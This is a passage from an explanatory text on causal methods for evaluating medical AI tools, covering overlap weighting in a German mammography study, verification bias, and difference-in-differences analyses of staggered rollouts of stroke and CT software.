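| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% | +20.5% (+6.2% to +32.9%) |

After adjustment, radiologists using AI found clearly more cancers with about the same number of recalls. Before adjustment, AI appeared to have caused many more recalls for a few more cancers detected.

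### Propensity scores and overlap weighting

A propensity score is the probability that a case would get the AI, given what was known about it before anyone chose:

e = P(A = 1 | X)

Here A = 1 means the case got the AI, and X stands for the recorded characteristics. Eisemann and colleagues used two characteristics, the "normal" tag and the reader set, meaning the two or three radiologists who read the exam. They estimated the score with logistic regression, a standard method for modelling probabilities.

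The invented example below uses only the reader set. Three pairs of radiologists each read 10,000 exams, and in every pair the software prevents two recalls per 1,000.

| Pair | Propensity score | Recalls per 1,000 with AI | Recalls per 1,000 without AI | Exams with AI × weight | Exams without AI × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 58 | 60 | 9,000 × 0.1 = 900 | 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 |
| B | 0.5 | 38 | 40 | 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 | 5,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 |
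| C | 0.1 | 28 | 30 | 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 | 9,000 × 0.1 = 900 |

Pair A recalls the most women and also uses AI most often, so the software seems to cause 14 extra recalls per 1,000. The crude recall rates are 49.3 per 1,000 with AI and 35.3 without it.

Overlap weighting corrects this in three steps:

1. Estimate the propensity score e for every exam.
2. Give each exam with AI a weight of 1 − e, and each exam without AI a weight of e.
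3. Compare the weighted averages of the two groups.

After weighting, each pair counts as much with AI as without it (last two columns). The recall rates become 40.1 with AI and 42.1 without it, so the difference is two, the true value.

A common alternative, inverse propensity weighting, gives each exam with AI a weight of 1/e and each exam without AI a weight of 1/(1 − e). If a reader set used AI for 999 of 1,000 exams, the one remaining exam would have a weight of 1,000, and its result could distort the study. Overlap weights never exceed 1. PRAIM had many reader sets that almost always or almost never used AI, so Eisemann and colleagues chose overlap weighting. Inverse weighting gave similar results after they excluded extreme propensity scores.

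### Why the recall difference changed sign

The tag is the obvious suspect, but the published counts show that it cannot explain the reversal. Recall was higher in the AI group for both kinds of exam:

| | Recalls per 1,000, AI group | Recalls per 1,000, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged "normal" | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Not tagged "normal" | 91.6 | 69.9 |

If both groups had the study's overall mix of tags, the recall rates would be 46.6 per 1,000 with AI and 36.4 without it. Correcting for the tag alone widens the gap from 6 to 10 recalls per 1,000.

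The reversal must come from the reader sets. The adjustment cut the AI group's recall rate from 44.5 to 37.4 but hardly changed the control group's. This would happen if PRAIM had reader sets like pair A, which recalled many women and nearly always used AI, because overlap weighting gives most of their exams very little weight.

These radiologists may always have recalled many women, or the software may have led them to do so. We could find out from their exams without AI, but they had few or none. The adjusted figure is good evidence that AI did not raise recall among radiologists who regularly read exams both with and without it, but it provides little evidence about the heaviest users.

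For cancer detection, the tag matters more. Correcting for the tag alone gives 6.9 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.6 without it, so the rate is 23% higher with AI, compared with 8% before correction. Also correcting for the reader sets reduces the difference to 17.6%.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting balances only the characteristics included in the score. PRAIM's score includes whether an exam had the "normal" tag, but an exam without the tag might be slightly unusual or show an obvious tumour. If radiologists were more likely to open one of these kinds than the other in Vara's viewer, the two groups would still differ after weighting.

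The AI group may have had a higher share of suspicious exams to begin with. Among exams without the "normal" tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The software scored every exam whichever viewer the radiologists used, so the viewer cannot have caused this difference. The difference would tend to inflate the AI group's detection rate, though balancing the reader sets may remove some or all of it. Other researchers can check by adding the trigger to the propensity score, because the paper's public dataset, also titled *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*, records it for every exam.

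Weighting also cannot make up for comparisons that the data lack. Of PRAIM's 547 reader sets, 387 contributed exams to the AI group and 485 to the control group, so only 325 contributed to both. The other 222 provide almost no information about the effect of AI. The adjusted result therefore describes women whose radiologists might plausibly have read the exam with or without AI, a narrower population than all women screened in Germany.

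Eisemann and colleagues chose this method after the original plan failed. They simulated data with the known bias, tried several methods, and kept the only one that removed the bias and had enough statistical power. This is a sensible way to choose, but it shows only that the method removes the simulated bias. They justify adjusting for just two factors with a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The public record of their code shows that they added this analysis in October 2024, during the third revision for the journal (Eisemann and Baltus, 2024, *Code & supporting documents*).

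The result held up under different analyses. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave a 19.0% increase in detection. Adding age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist to the adjustment left the increase at 17.6%.

### How reassuring is the placebo analysis?

Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which repeats the calculation with an intervention that cannot have any effect in place of the real one. Any difference that still appears must come from bias or chance. They found a difference of 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%) and concluded that no confounding remained.

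That conclusion is too strong. The placebo interval implies a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the test would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a true bias of 8%. Dividing the main result by 1.08 to remove such a bias would leave a 9% increase in detection, with an interval from about −2% to +21%, which includes zero. A bias of 11.6%, the upper end of the placebo interval, would leave an increase of about 5%.

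The placebo result makes it unlikely that bias produced the whole 17.6%, but it does not show whether the true increase was nearer 5% or 20%. The placebo analysis also keeps the main model's assumptions, so it is a better test for the bias the investigators modelled than for causes they left out.

The safety net provides evidence that depends less on comparing the two groups. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer, which is 0.8 per 1,000 exams in the AI group. The alerts added at most 204 detections, although Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists would otherwise have missed all of them. The dataset counts an alert as accepted if any one reader changed their mind, so in some of these cases the other reader may already have sent the exam to the conference. Radiologists who expect an alert may also clear exams more readily,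 so they might have caught some of these cancers without AI. Still, at least some of the 204 were very likely extra detections, and MASAI found a rise in detection under randomisation. AI probably did increase detection in PRAIM, but by an uncertain amount.

### What the extra cancers were

Ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive disease, accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women. Its detection rate rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose by only 8%, from 4.8 to 5.2, with an interval from −4% to +21%. Most of the extra cancers in MASAI were invasive, so overdiagnosis could explain more of the increase in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up to learn how much the extra detection reduces interval cancers.

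Radiologists found fewer grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive kind, with AI than without it. The adjusted rates were 0.6 per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without, a difference of 29% (interval from −48% to −1%). Software that reads a mammogram cannot reduce the number of tumours already in the breast, so the radiologists may have missed some, the two groups of women may have differed, or the result may be chance, since the study compared many subtypes. Missing data could also contribute, because 5.1% of invasive cancers in the AI group had no recorded grade, compared with 1.8% in the control group.

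Vara employees co-wrote the paper, and the data came from the database the company uses to monitor its product. The company therefore has an interest in the result, but anyone can rerun the analysis with the public data and code. The paper ends by calling for "urgent efforts" to include AI in screening guidelines, which goes further than an observational study without data on interval cancers can support.

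### Comparing only the flagged cases

Looking only at the cases that the software picked out creates another selection effect. In PRAIM, 38% of the women whom radiologists recalled after accepting an alert had cancer (204 of 541), compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. The software gives alerts only for the most suspicious mammograms, so we would expect a high share of cancers among these women, and the difference does not show that alerts make radiologists more than twice as accurate.

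The same problem affects the reading times. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on exams tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others, about 43% less. But clear mammograms are quicker to read with or without a tag, and the investigators could not measure reading times in the control group, so the 43% difference can't be taken as time saved.

### Knowing the truth only for people who had further tests

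Verification bias occurs when a test's result affects who has the further tests needed to learn whether they have the disease. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Software flags 500 women, including 45 of the 60, and only flagged women have further tests. The hospital will record 45 cancers, all of them flagged, so the software seems to have a sensitivity of 100%. Its real sensitivity is 75%, but nobody will know about the other 15 cancers until they cause symptoms or a later screen finds them.

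PRAIM has a milder form of this problem. It counted a cancer only when a biopsy or surgery after screening confirmed it, and its minimum follow-up of 200 days was meant to allow time for paperwork. We therefore know how many cancers radiologists found but not how many they missed. For example, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and we do not yet know how many of the women involved had cancer.

Screening can miss a large share of cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, found that the share of women with cancer was 0.64–0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening and 0.71–1.22% in studies that also counted interval cancers. The studies covered different populations, so the gap between these ranges is only a rough guide to the number missed.

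Missing follow-up can bias a study for or against the AI. The European Society of Radiology's *AI for reading screening mammograms* points out that studies of old mammograms cannot show what biopsies would have found in women whom only the software flagged. It argues that such studies overestimate the software's specificity and underestimate how many excess cancers it would lead doctors to diagnose. But if one of these women had a tumour that nobody biopsied, the study would count a correct flag as a false alarm, which would make the specificity look too low. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) acknowledges that it may have underestimated how much the software adds to double reading, because its follow-up was too short to identify interval cancers or those found at the next screen.

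Longer follow-up fixes much of this. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used mammograms from 50,000 British women screened in 2016, so the researchers had three years to count interval cancers before the pandemic disrupted screening.

Verification will become harder if radiologists stop reading the exams that software tags as normal. Vara received European clearance in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them, according to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026). PRAIM's investigators had estimated that if no radiologist had read any of the exams tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall 15% lower.

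The estimate includes the loss of the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among exams tagged "normal", but it cannot include any that they missed. They may well have missed some, because they found only 0.13 cancers per 1,000 "normal" exams, compared with 0.23 in the control group. This difference is based on only 45 cancers and could be due to chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer, but it would also appear if the tag made them less careful. A programme that adopts autonomous reading could keep checking for missed cancers by having radiologists read a random sample of the "normal" exams and by linking all "normal" exams to cancer registries.

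### The effect of using AI and the effect of offering it

Even if the weighting removed all the bias, PRAIM would estimate the effect of using the software on exams that radiologists might have read with or without it, not the intention-to-treat effect of offering it. Radiologists used Vara's viewer for 56% of exams. If using it helps detect one more cancer per 1,000 exams, and the effect is the same for every exam, then offering it helps detect about 0.56 more per 1,000. It is doubtful that the effect is the same for every exam, because the adjusted figure gives little weight to the radiologists who used the viewer most and least.

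Offering the software can also change exams that radiologists read without it. In PRAIM, some radiologists saw in the worklist that an exam had no "normal" tag, then opened it in their usual software. PRAIM counts these as control exams, but the radiologists had a hint from the AI and may have looked more carefully. If so, detection in the control group was higher than it would have been in a hospital without the software, and the comparison understates the software's benefit.

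Measuring the effect of offering the software would require similar sites or sessions without it, which PRAIM did not have. Investigators could randomise which sites get access, then compare all women screened at sites with access to all those screened at sites without it. They would have to include exams for which radiologists left the software closed, because excluding them would again let radiologists' choices affect which exams are compared.

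## What can a staggered rollout show?

Hospitals seldom all start using a new system on the same day, so results at those still waiting show what was changing anyway. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at hospitals without the system from the change over the same period at hospitals that adopted it. Constant differences between hospitals, such as sicker patients or better staff, cancel out because the method compares each hospital with its own earlier results. A trend over time also cancels out if it affects both groups equally.

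### Thrombectomy in English hospitals

Many severe strokes begin when a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Specialists can pull the clot out through a tube, an operation called thrombectomy, but they have only hours to do it. Most patients in England first reach a hospital that cannot perform the operation, so someone there has to spot the blockage on a scan and arrange a transfer. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Brainomix 360 Stroke, software that looks for blocked arteries and damaged tissue on brain scans.

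Twenty-six hospitals introduced the software for the evaluation, and the other 81 stroke hospitals in England were the comparison group. The before period ran from January 2019 to February 2020, when none of the 26 had the software. The after period ran from January 2022 to February 2023, when all of them did.

| | Thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients, before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
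| 26 evaluation hospitals | 23.5 (376 of 15,969) | 48.7 (751 of 15,428) | +25.2 | 2.07 |
| 81 other hospitals | 16.1 (1,431 of 88,712) | 26.8 (2,410 of 89,900) | +10.7 | 1.66 |

(The rates here come from the paper's counts. The paper prints 4.6% for the evaluation hospitals' later rate, but 751 of 15,428 is 4.9%.)

NHS England's *life changing ai support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates doubled at the evaluation hospitals. That is a before-and-after comparison, and the rate also rose by two thirds at the other hospitals. Difference-in-differences gives

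25.2 − 10.7 = 14.5 extra thrombectomies per 1,000 patients

The same calculation can be written as a regression:

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁Aᵢ + β₂Pₜ + δ(Aᵢ × Pₜ) + εᵢₜ

Aᵢ is 1 for evaluation hospitals and 0 for the others, and Pₜ is 1 in the later period and 0 in the earlier one. β₀ is 16.1, the other hospitals' starting rate. β₁ is 7.4, the amount by which the evaluation hospitals' starting rate was higher. β₂ is 10.7, the change that the method assumes all the hospitals would have had anyway. δ is 14.5, the effect. Analysts prefer the regression because it also gives a standard error and can include other variables, such as patients' ages.

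### The parallel-trends assumption

The subtraction gives the effect of the software only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. This is the parallel-trends assumption. If Y₀ is again the result without the software, the assumption is

E(Y₀ after − Y₀ before | A = 1) = E(Y₀ after − Y₀ before | A = 0)

The left-hand side is a counterfactual, so nobody can check it.

The assumption also depends on whether we measure change in absolute or proportional terms. The calculation above assumes that, without the software, the evaluation hospitals would have gained the same number of thrombectomies per 1,000 patients as the others, reaching a rate of 23.5 + 10.7 = 34.2. But suppose thrombectomy was growing by the same proportion everywhere, perhaps because doctors were treating more kinds of stroke. The evaluation hospitals' rate would then have reached 23.5 × 1.66, or about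 39. That lowers the estimated effect of the software from 14.5 to about 10 per 1,000 patients, or from about 220 extra operations to about 150 among the 15,428 patients in the later period.

Nagaratnam and colleagues used the ratio scale, and their logistic regression gives an odds ratio of 1.24, meaning that the odds of a thrombectomy grew by a factor 24% larger at the evaluation hospitals than elsewhere. Both scales favour the software here, but they can disagree. If the rate at the other hospitals had reached 35 per 1,000, it would have risen by 18.9, less than the 25.2 at the evaluation hospitals, but it would have multiplied by 2.17, more than the 2.07 at the evaluation hospitals. The software would then have seemed to help on the difference scale and to harm on the ratio scale.

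The choice of scale matters only because the two groups started at different rates. An evaluator who can choose the comparison hospitals should look for ones with a similar starting rate, since the two calculations then give nearly the same counterfactual. Otherwise it makes sense to choose the main scale before seeing the results, preferably one on which the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, and to report the results on both scales.

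### Event-study plots

Results from many earlier months let an evaluator check whether the groups were moving in parallel before adoption. An event study replaces the single effect with one for each period relative to the switch:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σ βₖDᵢₜᵏ + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is a constant for each site and λₜ a constant for each date. Dᵢₜᵏ is 1 if site i is k months past its own switch at time t, and k is negative before the switch. The analyst leaves out k = −1, so every βₖ measures the gap between the groups relative to the gap in the last month before adoption. On a plot of βₖ against k, the points before the switch should lie near zero, and those after it should move away from zero if the system works.

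Points that slope steadily before the switch suggest that the adopters were already improving faster than the others. A flat line is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel after the switch, because something else may have happened at the same time as the adoption. In England, for example, the Covid-19 pandemic fell between the two periods and may have disrupted some hospitals' stroke services more than others.

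The check can also miss a trend that is large enough to matter. Suppose the adopters were gaining 0.3 percentage points a quarter on the others, and the estimate of that trend has a standard error of 0.3. A test at the usual significance level would detect the trend only about one time in six. Yet a year after the switch, the trend would create an apparent benefit of 1.2 points even if the software did nothing. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the steepest trend that the earlier data can't rule out could explain the result.

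### When sites adopt at different dates

The calculation so far has two groups and two periods. In a staggered rollout, each site has its own "before" and "after". For years, the standard approach was to fit one regression to all the sites and dates:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is 1 when site i has the system at time t. Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects regression because it has a constant for each site and each date. They interpret β as the average effect.

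Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that β is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period comparison in the data. Some of these compare a site that has just switched on the system with one that has had it for years. If the effect grows over time, the second site is still improving, and the regression subtracts that improvement from the first site's gain as if it were a trend common to both.

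An invented example with three hospitals shows how badly this can go. Without the software, each hospital treats 10 of every 100 patients in time every year. The software adds 1 patient per 100 in its first year of use, 3 in its second and 6 in its third. Hospital A starts using it in year 2, B in year 3 and C in year 4.

| Patients per 100 treated in time | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
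| Hospital A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Hospital B | 10 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Hospital C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The software helps every hospital in every year of use. The average effect over the six hospital-years with software is (1 + 3 + 6 + 1 + 3 + 1) ÷ 6 = 2.5 patients per 100, but the regression gives −0.3, so the software appears to do harm.

One comparison behind this result is between hospitals C and A in years 3 and 4. C's rate rises by 1 when it gets the software, while A's rises by 3 because its staff are in their third year with it. Treating A as the control gives an estimated effect of 1 − 3 = −2.

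We can also calculate how much weight the regression gives to each effect. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, sets out the general formula. For a balanced table like this one, the weight for a hospital-year with the software is proportional to

1 − (share of years in which this hospital has it) − (share of hospitals that have it this year) + (share of all hospital-years with it)

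For hospital A in year 4, this is 1 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.25. After scaling the weights so that they add up to 1, the estimate is

β = 0.5(1) + 0.1(3) − 0.3(6) + 0.4(1) + 0(3) + 0.3(1) = −0.3

The first three terms are hospital A's effects in years 2, 3 and 4, the next two are B's, and the last is C's. A's gain of 6, the largest benefit in the table, lowers the estimate of the software's benefit. If the effect had been the same in every year, the weights would not have mattered, because they add up to 1.

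### How newer estimators avoid the problem

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, estimate a separate effect for each group of sites that adopted at the same time, in each later period. The comparison sites can be those that never adopt or, as *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains, those that have not adopted yet. For the group that adopted at time g, the effect at time t is

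ATT(g, t) = (change at group g from g − 1 to t) − (change at the comparison sites from g − 1 to t)

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the average effect on the sites that adopted. The analyst then averages these effects with weights that are never negative.

In the example, hospitals B and C are still waiting for the software in year 2, so A's effect that year is (11 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 1. In year 3 only C is waiting, and the effects are 3 for A and 1 for B. All three estimates are correct, and their average is 1.7. The method gives no estimate for year 4 because every hospital has the software by then, leaving none for comparison. The old regression can use year 4 only by treating hospitals that already have the software as controls.

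Another approach, which Hull calls imputation, fits the site and date constants using only the observations without the system. It uses them to predict what each site would have achieved without the system, then compares the prediction with the actual result.

The danger is smaller in practice than in the example. Hull used AI agents to find and repeat 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers. The old regression's estimate had the opposite sign in 14.9% of comparisons with an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and in 12.0% of comparisons with imputation. Much of this disagreement is noise. The probability that the old regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign was 2.4% in the first comparison and 0.7% in the second. The newer methods are less precise, with standard errors 40% larger on average for the first and 9% larger for the second.

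*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) repeated the exercise with 355 analyses from 40 papers in business journals and found sign changes in 25.1% and 18.0% of comparisons. The estimators disagreed most often when units entered and left the data, and when every unit eventually adopted. AI rollouts often end with every site using the system, so their evaluators have more reason than most economists to use a newer estimator.

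Researchers have used staggered rollouts to study language models on a petition platform and in customer support. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) applies both the old regression and newer estimators to software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet analysed the pulmonary embolism rollout this way.

### The first mammography software

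Medical imaging has already been through one long rollout, that of computer-aided detection for mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the technology in 1998, and it spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying clinics extra for using it in 2002. It relied on older pattern-recognition methods than today's marking software.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that introduced computer-aided detection software during those years, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity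 rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Across all 43 facilities, radiologists were less accurate when they used the software, with an AUC of 0.871 against 0.919.

Seven adopters is a small number, and their radiologists were new to the software. With more practice, they might have learned to ignore its false marks. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covers a later period, 2003 to 2009, when the software was familiar. It compares 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same, at 91.6% and 91.4%.

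This second study did not follow facilities as they adopted the software, so it is open to the same selection effects as PRAIM. Radiologists who used the software may have been less skilled to begin with. To address this, Lehman and colleagues also compared the same radiologists' readings with and without it. Sensitivity was lower with the software, with an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Neither study found that the software helped radiologists find more cancers, and because the studies have different weaknesses, together they are stronger evidence than either alone. By 2015 most American screening mammograms went through the software, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

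The result does not carry over to current AI, which raised cancer detection in the randomised MASAI trial. But it shows that a tool can spread widely before anyone compares adopters with non-adopters and finds that it does little. Fenton and colleagues published their comparison nine years after the tool was approved and five years after Medicare payments began.

### Two Beijing hospitals

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185,044 CT reports from two large hospitals in Beijing. In January 2019, Anzhen Hospital introduced software that finds lung nodules, which are small spots that may be cancer. Tsinghua Changgung Hospital introduced similar software in June 2021. The study measured how long junior radiologists took to draft a report, which is a process metric.

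The researchers compared chest scans with scans the software does not analyse, such as those of the head and abdomen, at the same hospital, rather than comparing the hospitals with each other. The same 74 radiologists wrote the reports on both kinds of scan, so a change in staff or in the hospital's general pace should affect both.

| Average minutes per report (adjusted) | Before AI | First year with AI | Second year with AI |
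|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest scans | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest scans | 6.09 | 7.18 | – |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | – |

At Anzhen, chest reports took 2.59 minutes (28%) less by the second year, while the time for other reports stayed the same. The published difference-in-differences estimate is −2.66 minutes (95% confidence interval −3.35 to −1.96). At Changgung, the time for chest reports rose by 0.90 minutes relative to other reports (interval −0.28 to 2.08), which is compatible with no change. Changgung adopted the system too late for the study to include a second year.

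The paper's pooled result for both hospitals is an increase of 0.86 minutes (interval 0.14 to 1.57). This is hard to reconcile with the separate results, a saving of 1.37 minutes at Anzhen over the whole period and an increase of 0.90 minutes at Changgung. The pooled figure almost equals Changgung's, even though Anzhen is the larger hospital.

The different adoption dates probably explain this. Anzhen switched early, so it supplied only 21% of the chest reports written before AI but 75% of those written afterwards. Its chest reports were also much slower to begin with. If each hospital had kept its original drafting times, this shift would have raised the average chest report from 6.7 to 8.4 minutes, while the average for other scans fell by 0.1 minutes. The calculation would then show a 1.8-minute increase even though the software had no effect. The model included a constant for each hospital,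 but that removes only differences shared by all of a hospital's reports. It could not remove this one, because Anzhen's chest reports took 1.9 minutes longer than its other reports, while Changgung's took 1.6 minutes less.

The separate results are therefore more informative than the pooled one. But the saving at Anzhen is weaker evidence than its narrow interval suggests. The data from before the software was introduced cover only nine months, April to December 2018. The second year with the software fell during the pandemic, which may have changed who had a chest scan. If more chest scans were of people with healthy lungs, the reports would have become quicker to write with or without AI. The head and abdomen scans used as controls cannot correct for a change that affects only chest scans, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these controls may be imperfect in this period.

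### Hospitals that were already improving

Early adopters may already be improving faster than other hospitals, and a difference-in-differences analysis would then attribute the widening gap to the software. The English hospitals in the formal evaluation belonged to four regional networks and began with a thrombectomy rate nearly 50% higher than that of other hospitals. Nagaratnam and colleagues note that staff there may have improved the rest of the stroke pathway during the evaluation.

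The researchers tried to avoid this problem by comparing patients within the evaluation hospitals, where clinicians used the software for only 54% of patients. Of those patients, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.57 after adjustment for age, severity and other factors, and 1.29 in a propensity-score analysis. The selection of patients can explain this gap, even if, as the researchers argue, the selection of hospitals cannot. At some hospitals, doctors may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they would be more likely to do that for patients who already looked like candidates for treatment.

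The figures for thrombolysis, a clot-dissolving drug treatment, suggest that this happened. Patients whose scans went through the software were almost twice as likely to receive it (17.7% against 9.0%). If the software had caused that gap, the overall rate at the evaluation hospitals should have risen by several points. It fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, with no sign of a gain relative to the other hospitals (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.88 to 1.01). The comparison between patients probably exaggerates the effect on thrombectomy too, so the comparison between hospitals deserves more weight.

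Neither comparison can show whether patients recovered better. The researchers had no clinical data from the other 81 hospitals, so they could not make a difference-in-differences estimate for disability. In the evaluation hospitals, 47.1% of patients with AI and 45.6% of those without it were independent or nearly so at discharge, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. Patients with AI had been healthier before their strokes, but their strokes were more severe.

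A stepped-wedge trial randomises the order in which sites adopt a system, so that the best-run hospitals don't systematically go first. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used this design at four Houston hospitals to test software that sends an alert to the stroke team's phones when a scan shows a blocked artery. The hospitals switched on the alerts one at a time, about six weeks apart. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the operation fell by 11.2 minutes (interval 4.2 to 18.2), from a median of 100 minutes.

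The order was not fully random, because the investigators chose to put the academic hospital last. When they also adjusted for the date, in case times were falling anyway, the estimate stayed at 11.3 minutes, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22.1. This adjustment typically widens the interval in a staggered rollout, because more hospitals have the software as time passes, which makes its effect hard to separate from a trend that was already under way.

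The share of patients who were independent after 90 days was 42% with the alerts and 32% without, but chance could easily produce that difference in a study of this size. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than saving 11 minutes should achieve. The investigators could not explain the fall. Differences between the patients are a more likely cause than the software, since the later group had less damage on their first scans and somewhat fewer blockages in the internal carotid artery.

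### Spillover between sites

Difference-in-differences needs comparison sites that the system does not affect. In England, five of the 81 comparison hospitals were using the software or a rival product at the end of the first period, and 56 were by the end of the second. The 14.5 extra thrombectomies per 1,000 therefore do not measure the effect of having the software compared with not having it.

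If the software works equally well everywhere, its true effect must be larger than 14.5 per 1,000, because the comparison hospitals got some of the benefit too. Suppose that, on average, half of the comparison patients in the later period were at hospitals with the software. The effect would then be 14.5 ÷ 0.5 = 29 per 1,000. But the evaluation hospitals' thrombectomy rate rose by only 25.2 in total, so without the software it would have fallen, at a time when doctors were offering the treatment to more kinds of patient. Either fewer than half of the comparison patients were at hospitals with the software, or something besides the software helped the evaluation hospitals. According to NHS England, every stroke centre in England has had such tools since the summer of 2024.

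Staff can also carry the effect from one site to another. Some doctors rotated between the four Houston hospitals, and a doctor who had learned to move faster with the alerts might also move faster at a hospital still waiting for them. This would make the software look less useful than it is. Shared resources can bias the result the other way. If the software leads one hospital to transfer more stroke patients, who take up the specialist centre's operating slots, patients from a hospital without the software may wait longer. The gap between the hospitals would then grow partly because the hospital without the software got worse.

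Evaluators can check for spillover by comparing adopters separately with nearby controls that share their staff or patients and with controls too far away to share either. If the two estimates differ, spillover is a likely reason.

### Too few sites

An evaluation can cover hundreds of thousands of patients and still provide very little independent information, because a new manager or a broken scanner affects everyone at a hospital together. The standard error should therefore depend mainly on how many hospitals adopted or waited. Analysts usually use clustered standard errors, which allow results from the same site to be similar, but these become unreliable when there are few sites. Hull left out comparisons with fewer than ten effective clusters for this reason.

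The English evaluation's confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.08 to 1.43, is almost exactly what we would get by treating every patient as independent. A standard error about 55% larger would make the interval include 1, and ordinary variation from hospital to hospital could easily make it that much larger. The evidence that the software raised thrombectomy rates is therefore weaker than the published P value of 0.0026 implies.

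In Beijing, the researchers clustered by radiologist, which gave them 74 clusters. But the hospitals made the decision to adopt, and there were only two. Because only one hospital adopted on each date, no calculation can determine how much of the change at Anzhen was specific to that hospital.

Only three of the four Houston hospitals had a random place in the rollout order, so there were six possible orders. A test that relies on the randomisation alone calculates the share of those orders that would have produced a result at least as striking as the real one, so its P value cannot be below one in six, or about 0.17. The published P value, below 0.01, also relies on assumptions about how hospitals and patients vary. If the investigators had randomised all four places, there would have been 24 possible orders and a minimum P value of about 0.04.

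Switching on the software everywhere at once gives even weaker evidence, because no hospital is still waiting for it and can serve as a comparison. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) is a before-and-after study of Västra Götaland in Sweden, where all seven stroke centres got Brainomix in June 2022. The median time from scan to thrombectomy fell from 47 minutes to 35 after adjustment, but patients' recovery did not differ significantly. The researchers also tried a model that allows for random differences between centres, but seven centres of very unequal size were too few for it to give stable results.

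## What comparisons remain when everyone already has the system?

Difference-in-differences needs sites that are still waiting for the system. Once every site has it, an evaluator can look for a comparison inside the service. A score may determine who gets a second reader, some radiologists may ignore the software, or the software may fail for a day. The evaluator can also ask managers to create a randomized comparison, even years after the launch. All these comparisons measure something narrower than whether AI helps, so the evaluator has to state the estimand with particular care.

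### Patients on either side of a cutoff

Many AI systems trigger an action when a score passes a cutoff, such as a second reading for every mammogram that scores above 5. A regression discontinuity design compares people who score just above the cutoff with people who score just below it.

Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain the design with a study by Goulden and colleagues, who asked whether the contrast dye in CT scans for pulmonary embolism harms the kidneys. Emergency departments usually ordered the scan when a blood test, the D-dimer, came back above 500 ng/mL. Patients above the cutoff were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, so comparing all patients would mix the effect of the dye with the effect of age. Patients just above and just below the cutoff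 were much more alike.

The effect at the cutoff c is

τ = lim(x↓c) E(Y | X = x) − lim(x↑c) E(Y | X = x)

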